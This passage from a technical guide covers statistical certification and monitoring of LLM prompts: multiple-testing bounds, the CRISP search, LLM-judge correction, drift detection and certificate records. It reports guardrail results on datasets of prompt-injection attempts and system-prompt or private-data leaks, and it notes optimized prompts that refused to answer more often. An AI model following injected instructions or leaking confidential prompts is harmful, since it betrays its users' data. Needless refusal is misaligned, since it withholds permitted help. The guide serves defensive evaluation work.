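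This is learn-then-test with the Bonferroni correction, so the certificate holds however step 4 picks from the certified set. Jawad and colleagues also prove a weak bound on how far the chosen prompt's true pass rate can fall below the best in the certified set. With 897 harmless examples and an extra 10% chance of error, the bound is 12 percentage points, and with 248 examples it is 22.

The limit on missed examples is stricter when the certification set is small. For $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=0.1$, a prompt may miss at most 5 of 149 harmful examples (3.4%), compared with 67 of 903 (7.4%). GEPA optimizes for average accuracy and does not specifically search for prompts that miss so few harmful examples, so the pool may not contain one.

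### Rationing access to the test data

A procedure can give the search a little information about test results at a time and track how much it has revealed, rather than withholding the results altogether. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) developed this idea, known as a reusable holdout. Rogers and colleagues turned it into a routine called Guess-and-Check, which Jawad and colleagues built into a prompt search named CRISP.

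CRISP starts from one seed prompt and runs for 20 rounds, with up to two rewrites in each. One rewrite starts from the certified prompt with the best pass rate in training and tries to let through harmless examples that it blocks. The other starts from the uncertified prompt that misses the fewest harmful training examples and tries to catch more of them. The model that does the rewriting sees only training examples, at most three mistakes and three correct answers at a time. Each new prompt then goes through Guess-and-Check:

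1. **Guess.** Calculate the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the training data. If it is above $\alpha$, reject the prompt without touching the certification data.
2. **Check.** Otherwise, calculate the same bound on the certification data. If the training bound is the higher of the two, release the training bound as the certificate. The search learns only that the check passed.
3. **Round.** If the check fails, round the missed rate on the certification data down to a coarse grid, add a safety margin, and release the result. Record a failure.
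4. **Stop.** If no grid is coarse enough to protect the data and fine enough to be valid, end the search.

The training bound isn't valid on its own because the rewrites were based on the training examples. It is a guess, and the check determines whether it was conservative enough.

After $i$ checks, $f$ of which failed, both bounds use the level

$$\beta=\frac{\delta\,c_i\,c_f}{\nu},\qquad c_j=\frac{6}{\pi^2(j+1)^2},\qquad \nu=\binom{i}{f}\prod_{l=1}^{f}N_l,$$

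where $N_l$ is the number of points on the grid used at the $l$-th failure. The proof imagines running the search for every possible sequence of check results. Once the training data and the rewriter's random choices are fixed, each sequence leads to a definite next prompt, so all the possible prompts form a tree that exists before anyone looks at the certification data. The number $\nu$ counts the branches with $i$ checks and $f$ failures. The levels over the whole tree therefore add up to at most $\delta$, and the Bonferroni argument works again, with the tree in place of the pool.

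A passed check adds no branches, so the search can continue for a long time if the guesses are right. On the largest dataset, with 301 harmful training examples and $\alpha=0.2$, a prompt may miss about 16% of them at the first check and about 12% at the eleventh. A failed check restricts the search much more. If the eleventh check failed, the search would either end or continue with the next $\beta$ divided by several thousand.

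With a small training set, the allowance runs out after a few checks. One of the datasets has 58 harmful training examples. At $\alpha=0.1$, the formula allows at most four checks, and by the fourth a prompt has to catch all 58.

*TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) limits what the search learns from the data more simply, by revealing only whether each rewrite was accepted. A search with $T$ proposals and at most $k$ acceptances has at most $(T+1)^k$ possible histories, which adds $k\ln(T+1)$ to the logarithm that determines the sample size. For 100 proposals and at most 5 acceptances, this term is about 23, compared with 4.6 for a fixed pool of 100 prompts. At $\delta=0.1$, Hoeffding's bound then requires nearly four times as many inputs as for the fixed pool.

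### Results on four guardrail datasets

Jawad and colleagues tested both methods with $\delta=0.1$. BIPIA and Deepset contain attempts to override a model's instructions. The other two datasets contain replies that leak a confidential system prompt or disclose private information. The certification sets had 903 harmful and 897 harmless examples for BIPIA, 149 and 248 for Deepset, 140 and 138 for system prompt leaks, and 889 and 909 for disclosures of private information. The table gives the results on separate test data.

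| Dataset and guardrail model | α | CPS: harmful missed | CPS: harmless passed | CRISP: harmful missed | CRISP: harmless passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, GPT-4o-mini | 0.1 | 6% | 84% | 2% | 58% |
| | 0.2 | 12% | 86% | 11% | 86% |
| | 0.3 | 25% | 88% | 20% | 86% |
| Deepset, GPT-4o-mini | 0.1 | none certified | | 2% | 83% |
| | 0.2 | 5% | 97% | 13% | 95% |
| | 0.3 | 16% | 96% | 11% | 96% |
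| BIPIA, GPT-5.4-mini | 0.1 | none certified | | 1% | 78% |
| | 0.2 | none certified | | 14% | 85% |
| | 0.3 | 17% | 86% | 18% | 89% |
| Deepset, GPT-5.4-mini | 0.1 | none certified | | 4% | 94% |
| | 0.2 | 9% | 99% | 5% | 99% |
| | 0.3 | 15% | 100% | 9% | 100% |
| Leaks, GPT-5.4-mini | 0.3 | 21% | 78% | 8% | 60% |
| Disclosures, GPT-5.4-mini | 0.3 | 15% | 97% | 22% | 96% |

Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on the test data. CRISP certified a prompt in all 14 settings, but CPS certified none in four of them. In the other ten, CPS let more harmless examples through in five, CRISP did in one, and they tied in four. CRISP's advantage was in finding a qualifying prompt more often, but it sometimes did so by choosing one that blocked many harmless requests.

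The comparison doesn't show that feedback from the certification data caused the difference in results. CRISP's rewriter was given the limit and the harmful examples that the prompt missed, whereas GEPA was optimizing average accuracy. GEPA also had little data, since each of its 20 runs used a sample a fifth the size of the training set, or about 26 examples for Deepset. Jawad and colleagues didn't run a fairer test, in which CRISP's rewriter would produce a fixed pool of prompts from the training data alone and that pool would then be certified with Bonferroni.

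CRISP was run on 50 random splits of BIPIA with GPT-4o-mini. At $\alpha=0.2$, it certified a prompt in 49 splits, and all 49 prompts met the limit on test data. At $\alpha=0.3$, it certified a prompt in all 50 splits, and all of them met the limit. The average missed rates were 9% and 15%, respectively, so the procedure was cautious. The splits overlap because they come from the same examples, so they are weaker evidence than 50 independent datasets would be.

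A long search also brought little benefit. In one BIPIA run at $\alpha=0.2$, the seed prompt failed, but a single rewrite produced a certified prompt that passed 50% of harmless test examples. By round 10 the pass rate was 83%, and another 30 rounds didn't change the chosen prompt.

### Testing each accepted edit

Many optimizers use greedy acceptance, replacing the current prompt whenever a rewrite scores higher on the same small dataset. In *PACE*, Shawn (2026) proposes a betting test instead. Both prompts run on the same inputs, and the test ignores inputs that both get right or both get wrong. The test starts with one unit of money. It multiplies the money by 1.5 each time only the rewrite is right, and by 0.5 each time only the current prompt is right. It accepts the rewrite if the money reaches 20 units and rejects it if the inputs run out first.

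If the rewrite is no better, each bet is fair or unfavorable, so by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. This limits the chance of replacing a prompt with one that is no better, but it doesn't limit the accepted prompt's error rate, which can still be far above the shop's tolerance.

The guarantee also applies to only one rewrite at a time, so a search that tries 100 useless rewrites may accept five on average. The guarantee also requires inputs that had no influence on the rewrite, but PACE reuses the same inputs throughout the search. Shawn acknowledges both points and treats the effect of reuse as a question for experiments. *SGM* (2025) uses a single error budget for all attempts in a run. This gives a stronger guarantee, but gathering enough evidence may still be impractical.

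Shawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models with 40 reused inputs, and judged the accepted edits on 120 others. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction that a rewrite could remove. Greedy acceptance made three or more changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no improvement. PACE accepted only the real improvement. In another experiment, no large gain was available and the models answered with some randomness. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run. Depending on the model, 72% to 100% of these changes brought no improvement, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE made fewer than one change per run.

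An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of inputs did about as well in both experiments, so the benefit came mainly from requiring some evidence. The planted improvement was also very large, at 57 to 74 percentage points. PACE needs at least eight wins to reach 20 units, because $1.5^7$ is 17.1 and $1.5^8$ is 25.6. With 40 inputs, the rewrite therefore has to score at least 20 percentage points higher than the current prompt, which few rewrites of a decent prompt do.

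Testing only average performance can also let performance on one group of inputs get steadily worse. Hamm and Zhang ran prompt-editing loops on several kinds of reasoning task. Without a separate check on each kind, performance on one of them fell too far at some point in 13 of 30 runs, even while the average rose. Comparing performance on each kind with its starting level, or with its best level so far, prevented this in all 30 runs. Comparing only with the current prompt doesn't give the same protection, because small permitted losses can add up.

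### Acceptance rules over whole runs

A rule that makes fewer mistakes doesn't necessarily lead to a better final prompt. Hu and Tang compared several rules with greedy acceptance in their pre-registered study. Select-then-confirm picks the best rewrite on half of the selection items and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half. The pilot-calibrated gate uses an earlier run to estimate how often rewrites help, then accepts a rewrite if its expected true gain is positive. The table shows each rule's gain in held-out accuracy minus the gain from greedy acceptance, with 16 selection items and eight runs per setting.

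| Model and task | Select-then-confirm | Pilot-calibrated gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | +2.1 ± 3.6 | −1.3 ± 3.0 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −1.7 ± 1.2 | +1.1 ± 0.7 |
| 7B, TREC | −6.4 ± 1.9 | −2.5 ± 2.4 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | −0.4 ± 1.6 | −5.7 ± 1.6 |
| **All settings** | **−1.6 ± 1.2** | **−2.1 ± 1.1** |

The two overall differences aren't statistically significant, but neither rule shows any sign of an advantage. The pre-registered comparison didn't include PACE. The most similar rule included was McNemar's test, which makes the same paired comparison with a fixed number of items. On TREC, McNemar's test ended 7.4 points below greedy acceptance for the smaller model and 12.3 points below for the larger one.

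With 16 items, a new prompt must have at least five wins and no losses to pass McNemar's test at the 5% level, which is a measured gain of 31 points. To pass PACE, it would need eight wins, or 50 points. Rules this strict reject most real improvements along with the false ones.

Greedy acceptance may also accept fewer bad rewrites than the low rate of real improvements would suggest. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of rewrites in Hu and Tang's exploratory runs were real improvements. However, a current prompt that won through luck keeps its inflated score when the items are reused, and later rewrites have to beat that score. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. Their data are consistent with it, though they didn't isolate the cause. The loss of accuracy that Shawn found when no real gain was available appeared in their exploratory runs but not in the pre-registered ones.

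*SAGE* (2026) reports better results for a paired test that gives extra weight to inputs the current prompt gets right and the rewrite gets wrong. Across five benchmarks and four models, the test helped most on tasks where greedy acceptance did the most damage. The value of a stricter rule thus seems to depend on how harmful the rewrites are and how large the real gains are.

Earlier mistakes matter little if a team deploys only the final prompt and tests it on fresh messages first. Testing each edit matters more when every accepted prompt goes straight into use.

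### Reporting a score after a search

Some users want an honest estimate of what a search achieves rather than approval of one prompt. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang and colleagues developed SIREN for this purpose. It starts when the search is over, with a fixed shortlist of prompts and a separate set of labelled items. It splits these items in half at random ten times. In each split, the scores on one half determine a weight for every prompt,

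$$w_k=\frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}},$$

where $s_k$ is the accuracy of prompt $k$ and $\tau=1$. The other half measures the weighted average accuracy. SIREN averages the ten results and gets a confidence interval by repeatedly reweighting the items at random, without rerunning the search. The theory requires a fixed shortlist, a large number of items and weights that change smoothly with the scores.

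Zhang and colleagues tested this on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, with 11 open-weight models, two search methods and budgets from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens (words or word fragments). The winner's reported score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points higher than the study's reference value, while SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of it.

Most of that difference seems to come from the choice of reference, which is the accuracy of SIREN's own weighted rule. With $\tau=1$, the weights hardly favour good prompts. Two prompts that score 30% and 40% get weights of 47.5% and 52.5%. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average accuracy, and the best prompt should score higher than that even without luck. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the fresh-data accuracy of the rule it was meant to describe, the average errors were almost the same, at 0.22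 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN.

SIREN can estimate how well a search followed by a weighted random choice of prompt would perform. It can't certify the one prompt the shop plans to deploy, and its theory doesn't cover open-ended searches.

### Bounds without held-out data

Another approach allows for every prompt that anyone could write. Before looking at the data, the shop gives each possible prompt $\lambda$ a share $P(\lambda)$ of $\delta$, with the shares adding up to at most 1. A language model can supply them, as the probability it gives to the prompt's text. This is Bonferroni with unequal shares, and with Hoeffding's inequality it gives

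$$R(\lambda)\le\hat R(\lambda)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(\lambda))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for all prompts at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The bound therefore holds even for a prompt written to fit the same $n$ examples. Short, natural prompts have a high probability and get a tighter bound, while long and unusual ones pay a penalty.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, applied a related family of results, PAC-Bayes bounds, to a hate-speech task with 150 to 300 examples. Using Gemini 2.0 Flash, they had an optimizer minimize the bound itself. The best result was the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a 90% upper bound of 46.8% on its error and a test error of 11.2%. A much longer prompt, optimized for accuracy, had a test error of 14.1% and a bound of 163%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. The confidence intervals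 for all the test errors overlap, so the experiment doesn't show that minimizing the bound leads to better prompts.

Madras and colleagues say their best bound is probably too high to be useful. If the shop held back 150 examples and the prompt failed on 17 of them, an error rate similar to the one in their test, the exact 90% bound would be about 15%. In 2023, Akinwande and colleagues obtained bounds within a few points of the test error, but on image tasks with around 10,000 examples. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) obtained useful bounds for safety classifiers without held-out data. They did this by fine-tuning models with very small changes that compress to few bits, but they did not apply the method to prompts.

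## Automatic grading, changed inputs and changed models

Every bound so far, with or without held-out data, concerns the error rate that the shop measured. It is informative about real use only if the grades are correct, the inputs resemble those in the test, and the model, its settings and the surrounding software stay the same. If one of these conditions fails, more executions or a smaller $\delta$ will not make the guarantee hold.

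### When the grader makes mistakes

Human labels are expensive, so many teams have a language model grade the outputs. Suppose such a judge misses 30% of failures but never fails a correct output. A prompt with a true error of 25% then has a measured error of 17.5%. At $\alpha=0.2$ and $\delta=0.1$, the exact test wrongly approves this prompt 22% of the time with 100 executions, 76% with 1,000 and more than 99.9% with 5,000. The approval rate rises because more executions give a more precise estimate of the measured error, which is below the 20% limit.

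*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that the raw pass rate is generally biased unless the judge is perfect, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers rarely cancel out. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) measured such mistakes in a commercial question-answering system by comparing five automatic metrics with three people's grades on a sample of answers. The best metric accepted an estimated 37.5% of the wrong answers on the company's own test set but 10% on HotpotQA. A judge's error rate on one task is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on another, although the sample contained few wrong answers and the 90% interval for the first figure runs from 19% to 58%.

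If the shop knows the judge's error rates, it can move the limit. Let $c$ be the share of failures that the judge catches and $f$ the share of good outputs that it wrongly fails. A prompt with a true error of exactly $\alpha$ then has a measured error of

$$\alpha'=f+(c-f)\,\alpha.$$

For the judge above, $\alpha'$ is 0.7 × 20% = 14%, and the measured 17.5% is too high to pass.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, estimate $c$ and $f$ from a small set of outputs graded by both a person and the judge, then lower the limit further to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. Suppose a person finds 40 failures among 200 outputs, and the judge catches 28 of them but wrongly fails 8 of the 160 good outputs. The adjusted limit is 18% before the allowance. With it, the measured error over 5,000 judge-graded executions must be below 15.3% at $\delta=0.1$. About 93% of the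 variance behind the allowance comes from the 200 human grades, so adding more judge grades would barely reduce it.

This is worth doing only if the judge is very accurate. Under Feng and colleagues' formula, a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly fails 5% of good outputs makes the test slightly weaker than one using only the human grades, for a prompt with a 10% error rate and a 20% limit. The guarantee is also looser than their abstract suggests, because it relies on a normal approximation. The chance of a wrong approval can exceed $\delta$ by an amount that shrinks as the sample sizes grow.

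### Correcting the judge with human labels

Prediction-powered inference uses the same two kinds of data differently. It takes the judge's average on many inputs and adds the average disagreement between person and judge on a few:

$$\hat R_{\mathrm{PPI}}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde\ell^{\,J}_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i-\ell^{\,J}_i\right).$$

Here $\tilde\ell^{\,J}_j$ is the judge's grade on one of $N$ inputs without human labels, while $\ell_i$ and $\ell^{\,J}_i$ are the human and judge grades on one of $n$ inputs with them. Suppose the judge grades 17.5% of 2,000 executions as failures. On 200 others, a person marks 50 as failures and the judge marks 35, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. Adding this difference to the judge's 17.5% gives a corrected estimate of 25%.

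The estimate adds the judge's bias once and subtracts it once, so the bias cancels on average. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves this for samples of any size. The judge's quality does affect the precision. In the example, the estimate is as precise as one from about 450 human labels. If the judge instead gave the wrong grade 30% of the time on good and bad outputs alike, the estimate would be only as precise as one from about 124 human labels, and the shop would do better to ignore the judge and use its 200 labels alone.

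The judge that slightly weakened Feng and colleagues' test helps here. With plenty of judge grades, 200 human labels are as informative as about 335 would be without the judge. Feng and colleagues found that prediction-powered tests were usually more powerful than their own. They defend their test as a way to see how good a judge needs to be.

### R-AutoEval+

The shop doesn't know beforehand how far to trust its judge. Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*, let the data decide. Their method, R-AutoEval+, places bets on corrected losses, and the resulting money is an e-value. The judge writes a label for each input instead of grading each output, so one set of human labels serves every prompt in the pool. For one prompt, the procedure is:

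1. Divide the unlabelled inputs into $n$ batches of $r$, one batch for each human-labelled input.
2. Choose several reliance levels $\rho$ between 0, which ignores the judge, and 1, which applies the full correction. Park and colleagues used ten.
3. For each human-labelled input and each level, calculate the corrected loss
$$\ell_i^{(\rho)}=\frac{\rho}{r}\sum_{j\in\text{batch }i}\tilde\ell^{\,J}_j+\ell_i-\rho\,\ell_i^{\,J}.$$
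4. Give each level its own pot, starting with a tenth of a unit of money. After each labelled input, multiply the pot by $1+\mu(\alpha-\ell_i^{(\rho)})$, with a stake $\mu$ that depends only on earlier results.
5. Certify the prompt if the pots together reach $1/\delta$, or $N/\delta$ with the Bonferroni correction for $N$ prompts.

At every level, the corrected loss equals the true error on average. So if the prompt is unreliable, no pot is expected to grow, and the guarantee holds for any judge and any sample size. Park and colleagues describe the procedure with weights that shift towards the levels whose pots have grown most, which is algebraically the same as keeping the pots separate.

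When the judge is poor, the pots that rely on it stop growing, and the total comes to depend on the pot that doesn't use it. In a simulation with a true error of 10% and a limit of 12%, the weight settled near $\rho=0.9$ when the judge was right 99% of the time, near 0.5 when it was right 90% of the time, and near 0 when it was right 70% of the time.

In theory, R-AutoEval+ needs no more human labels on average than either a test that uses only human labels or one that relies fully on the correction, but this holds only in the limit of very small $\delta$. At $\alpha=0.2$ and $\delta=0.1$, with every pot betting close to its maximum, a prompt that never fails needs 11 human labels without a judge and 15 with R-AutoEval+, even if the judge is perfect. R-AutoEval+ needs more because nine-tenths of the money starts in pots with lower maximum stakes, which are lower because corrected losses can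 range from $-\rho$ to $1+\rho$.

Park and colleagues tested the method on the instruction-induction tasks with 25 prompts per task. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and also acted as the judge, with one to seven worked examples. Each test used 200 human labels, nine unlabelled inputs per label, $\delta=0.1$ and the Bonferroni correction. On average over the tasks, R-AutoEval+ certified shorter prompts than either alternative however many examples the judge was given, and the chosen prompts met the required accuracy.

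For this experiment, the paper reports only the lengths of the prompts, not the number of labels saved. The comparison also favours the judge, because for each task Park and colleagues set $\alpha$ to the lowest value at which full reliance on the strongest judge certified a prompt. A shop that chose $\alpha$ this way on its own certification data would lose its guarantee. In a second experiment, on choosing a compressed version of a model, R-AutoEval+ did better than both alternatives with good judges and about as well as human labels alone with the weakest judge.

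Farzaneh and Simeone do report a saving in labels, but for wireless scheduling. With 80 true labels, the full-reliance method certified 94% of the reliable settings, compared with 59% when using true labels alone. They simulated the judge by adding a small bias to a compressed version of the true losses, so the correction removed about 99% of the variance, far more than it does with any real judge of text.

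### When the inputs change

Suppose a prompt misfiles 5% of easy messages and 50% of hard ones, such as complaints that mention both a late parcel and a refund. If a fifth of messages are hard, the overall error is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%. If that share doubles to two fifths after Christmas, the error rises to 23%. The prompt and the model are the same, but at $\alpha=0.2$ the prompt is no longer reliable once hard messages exceed a third of the traffic.

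If the shop can tell the two kinds apart, it can bound each separately. Say the prompt fails on 10 of 200 easy messages and 100 of 200 hard ones. The 95% upper bounds are 8.3% and 56.0%, and both hold together with at least 90% confidence. For a share $h$ of hard messages, the overall error is then at most

$$(1-h)\times 8.3\%+h\times 56.0\%,$$

which stays below 20% as long as hard messages make up no more than 24% of the traffic. The shop can check that share every week without labelling the correct categories. This works if the error within each kind stays the same.

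Often nobody can name the kinds in advance. Prompt Risk Control has a version for this case, in which Zollo and colleagues combine labelled inputs from the old use with unlabelled inputs from the new one:

1. Train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and use it to estimate a weight for each labelled input, which is how much more common such inputs are in the new use.
2. Keep each labelled input with a probability proportional to its weight.
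3. Calculate the usual upper bound on the losses of the inputs that remain.
4. Raise the bound to allow for uncertainty in the weights.
5. Read off the chosen measure, which can be the mean or one of the tail measures.

If the share of hard messages rises from one fifth to two fifths, hard messages have a weight of 2 and easy ones 0.75. Out of 80 hard and 320 easy messages, the shop would keep all the hard ones and about 120 of the easy ones, so the adjustment discards half of the labelled data. A larger change discards more. The weights may also be wrong with some probability $\delta_w$, which adds to $\delta$.

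Zollo and colleagues tried this on a chatbot, using 40,000 scored ordinary queries and about 39,000 unscored queries that people had written to provoke harmful replies. They bounded the median toxicity for one prompt, with $\delta$ and $\delta_w$ both at 0.05. The bound from the ordinary queries failed because it was 0.00078, slightly below the 0.00083 observed on the hostile ones. The adjusted bound of 0.0154 held, but it was nearly 19 times the observed value. A bound on the median gives little information about the worst replies, which are the main concern with hostile users.

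The method needs a random sample of the new inputs, so it can't protect against a change that hasn't happened yet. It also requires the correct answer for each input to stay the same. If the shop changes its returns policy and "returns" becomes the wrong category for some messages, only new labels will reveal the problem. The same is true if the shop starts selling gift cards and receives questions unlike any in the old sample.

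### When the model changes

Most users rent a model that runs on the provider's computers. Zollo and colleagues note that their guarantee covers such a model only if nobody modifies it without the user's knowledge. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 hosted models from 10 providers over more than four months, and concludes that undisclosed changes are pervasive, even for open models. Each check asks for a single word fragment and compares the probabilities that the model assigns to it over time. The checks cost about 14 cents a year per model at GPT-4.1 prices, but they work only if the provider reveals these probabilities, and they don't show whether the shop's error rate went up or down.

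A model's behaviour can change a lot while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests. A dated model name reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the provider can still change the software that serves the model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) mentions routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests.

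Model replacements are easier to study when they are announced. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, sent identical requests to three successive OpenAI models, running each of 900 test items 50 times per model. They counted an item as clearly better or worse if its pass rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Clearly better, 5.5 to Sol | Clearly worse, 5.5 to Sol |
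|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA (knowledge) | 63.4% | 65.7% | 67.1% | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Omni-MATH hard (mathematics) | 45.7% | 53.0% | 48.9% | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 62.8% | 64.6% | 60.7% | 6.7% | 13.3% |

The newest model was worse than its predecessor on two of the three benchmarks, and it did clearly worse on some items even where the average rose. Its loss of 3.9 points on IFBench shrank to 0.04 with a grader that ignores surface formatting. A shop that requires an exact match could see a similar loss if a new model starts adding a full stop after "billing". Xu and Wu picked benchmarks that the models neither always pass nor always fail, so results on an easy sorting task would probably change less.

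Keeping an old prompt can also work well. Casey and colleagues had to replace Claude 3 Haiku and ran its prompt unchanged on the candidates. On their company's test set, the change in the share of correct answers ranged from a drop of 9.3 points with Amazon's Nova Micro to a gain of 12.8 points with Claude 4.5 Haiku. They dropped two other models for failing to produce the required format. Adapting the prompt to one of the finalists, Nova 2 Lite, did not clearly improve results overall. Two versions produced by MIPROv2 gained 6.6 and 8.0 points on the company's test set but did not improve on HotpotQA, and both declined to answer more often.

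Few developers seem to test when they switch models. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studied code changes on GitHub that moved applications away from retired models, and estimates that 82% came after the shutdown date. Only 4.5% of the descriptions of these changes mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, although many developers may test without writing it down. Notice of a retirement is at least 60 days for Anthropic's models and six months for OpenAI's generally available models, but can be as little as two weeks for some previews. One tool for identifying dog breeds had error-handling code that hid the shutdown, and it answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

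### Comparing the old model with the new

A new model calls for a new test, but the shop can save labels if it acts before the old model disappears. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring how often two versions of a system choose different outcomes for the same request:

$$D=\mathbb{P}\left(g_{\text{old}}(x)\ne g_{\text{new}}(x)\right).$$

In the shop example, the outcome is the chosen category. When both versions choose the same category, they are either both right or both wrong, so their error rates can't differ by more than $D$, which can be measured without labels.

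Suppose the 95% upper bound on the old version's error is 14.0%, from 8 failures in 100. The shop runs both versions on 1,000 recent messages and they disagree on 20, which gives a 95% upper bound of 2.9% on $D$. The new version's error is then at most 16.9%, with at least 90% confidence. If the versions disagree often, the bound is too loose to be useful and the shop needs labels. Random variation also counts as disagreement. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that in a 2023 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions, a single version gave different answers on 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions.

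This shortcut suits tasks with a fixed set of answers. For summaries, almost every output will differ in wording. *RADE* warns that comparing only types of outcome, such as answering or refusing, misses changes in content.

If prompts fail with the new version, *Prompt Migration* (2025) recommends rewriting them and rerunning the tests until all of them pass. That is a sensible way to repair a prompt, but a new certificate still requires fresh messages.

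### Monitoring graded samples

Some changes come without notice, so the shop should also keep grading a few messages from daily use. It has to draw them at random from all traffic rather than from complaints, which come only from customers who noticed a mistake and reported it.

The shop can use the betting test for this by betting instead that the prompt has become unreliable. After each graded message, it multiplies its money by $1+b(\ell-\alpha)$, with $b$ between 0 and $1/\alpha$, and raises the alarm if the total reaches 10 units. As long as the true error stays at or below $\alpha$, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%.

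With $\alpha=0.2$ and the best stake, the alarm goes off after about 38 messages if the error rate jumps to 35%, and after about 310 if it rises only to 25%. At ten graded messages a day, that is about four days or a month. The money shrinks while the prompt works well, so after a long good period it takes many failures to win it back. The shop should therefore start a new bet regularly, such as every month, and divide the 10% among the bets.

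Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest a cheaper monitor that needs no labels. It stores the distribution of responses from the original test and compares later responses with it. If a dog-breed tool suddenly gave only one answer, the comparison would show it on the first day. In the shop's live traffic, a shift may come from the customers or from the model, but rerunning a fixed set of messages isolates the model. The comparison misses failures that leave the distribution unchanged, such as when the prompt starts filing 50 delivery messages a day under "returns" and 50 returns under "delivery".

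### When to retest and what it costs

The shop should retest when it changes the model, the settings, the prompt or the software that reads the output, when the mix of inputs leaves the range the certificate covers, or when a monitor triggers an alert. The old certificate doesn't apply until the new test passes.

A retest adds to the total chance of a wrong approval if it can approve something new. Suppose the provider replaces the model ten times, and the shop tests its prompt on fresh messages each time at $\delta=0.1$. If the prompt is unreliable with every new model, the chance of at least one wrong approval can reach $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%. To keep the total at 10%, the shop can test at $\delta=0.01$ each time. For a prompt with a 10% error rate, that roughly doubles the number of messages each test needs, from 63 to 134. If the number of retests is unknown, the shop can use the same decreasing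 values of $\delta$ as for prompts that it adds during testing.

A retest that can only withdraw an approval doesn't raise the chance of a wrong approval. A shop might reasonably apply $\delta$ to each certificate separately if it can quickly reverse a bad decision, but it can't then claim 90% confidence for the whole series.

With $\delta$ divided this way, the same labelled messages can serve for several models, provided that nobody has used results on these messages to adjust the prompt or choose the model. But the messages become less representative over time.

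### What a certificate should record

Another person should be able to repeat the calculation and see where the result applies. The table shows what the shop could record for its test of five prompts on 200 messages.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Candidates | Full text of all five prompts and the date on which the shop fixed the list |
| Requirement | Loss of 1 for a wrong category and 0 otherwise; α = 0.2; δ = 0.1; FWER control |
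| Inputs | 200 messages drawn at random from all those received in November; share of hard messages |
| Grading | Who assigned the labels and how they settled disagreements; for an automatic judge, its version, prompt and measured error rates |
| Model | Provider, dated model name, dates of the runs, temperature or reasoning setting |
| Software | Version of the code that reads the category; any tools or documents available to the model |
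| Test | Exact binomial p-values with Holm's procedure; number of messages fixed in advance |
| Result | 22, 27, 30, 33 and 38 failures; the first two prompts certified |
| Earlier tests | Every previous attempt, including failures, and the share of δ it used |
| Expiry | Changes that end the certificate, and the monitoring in place |

The shop should keep every output as well as the totals. Xu and Wu published all their responses, so others can grade them by a different rule without querying a model that may have changed. Stored outputs also help when customers may not be getting the model named in compliance documents, a problem that *Silent Updates* (2026) describes. A checker can rerun the same messages and compare the new answers with the stored ones.

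Earlier attempts are the hardest item to check. If the shop tested 40 prompts and listed only five, the arithmetic would still be correct, and a reader could not learn about the other 35 from the file. Giving an outsider the plan and the list of candidates before the first run makes such an omission much harder.
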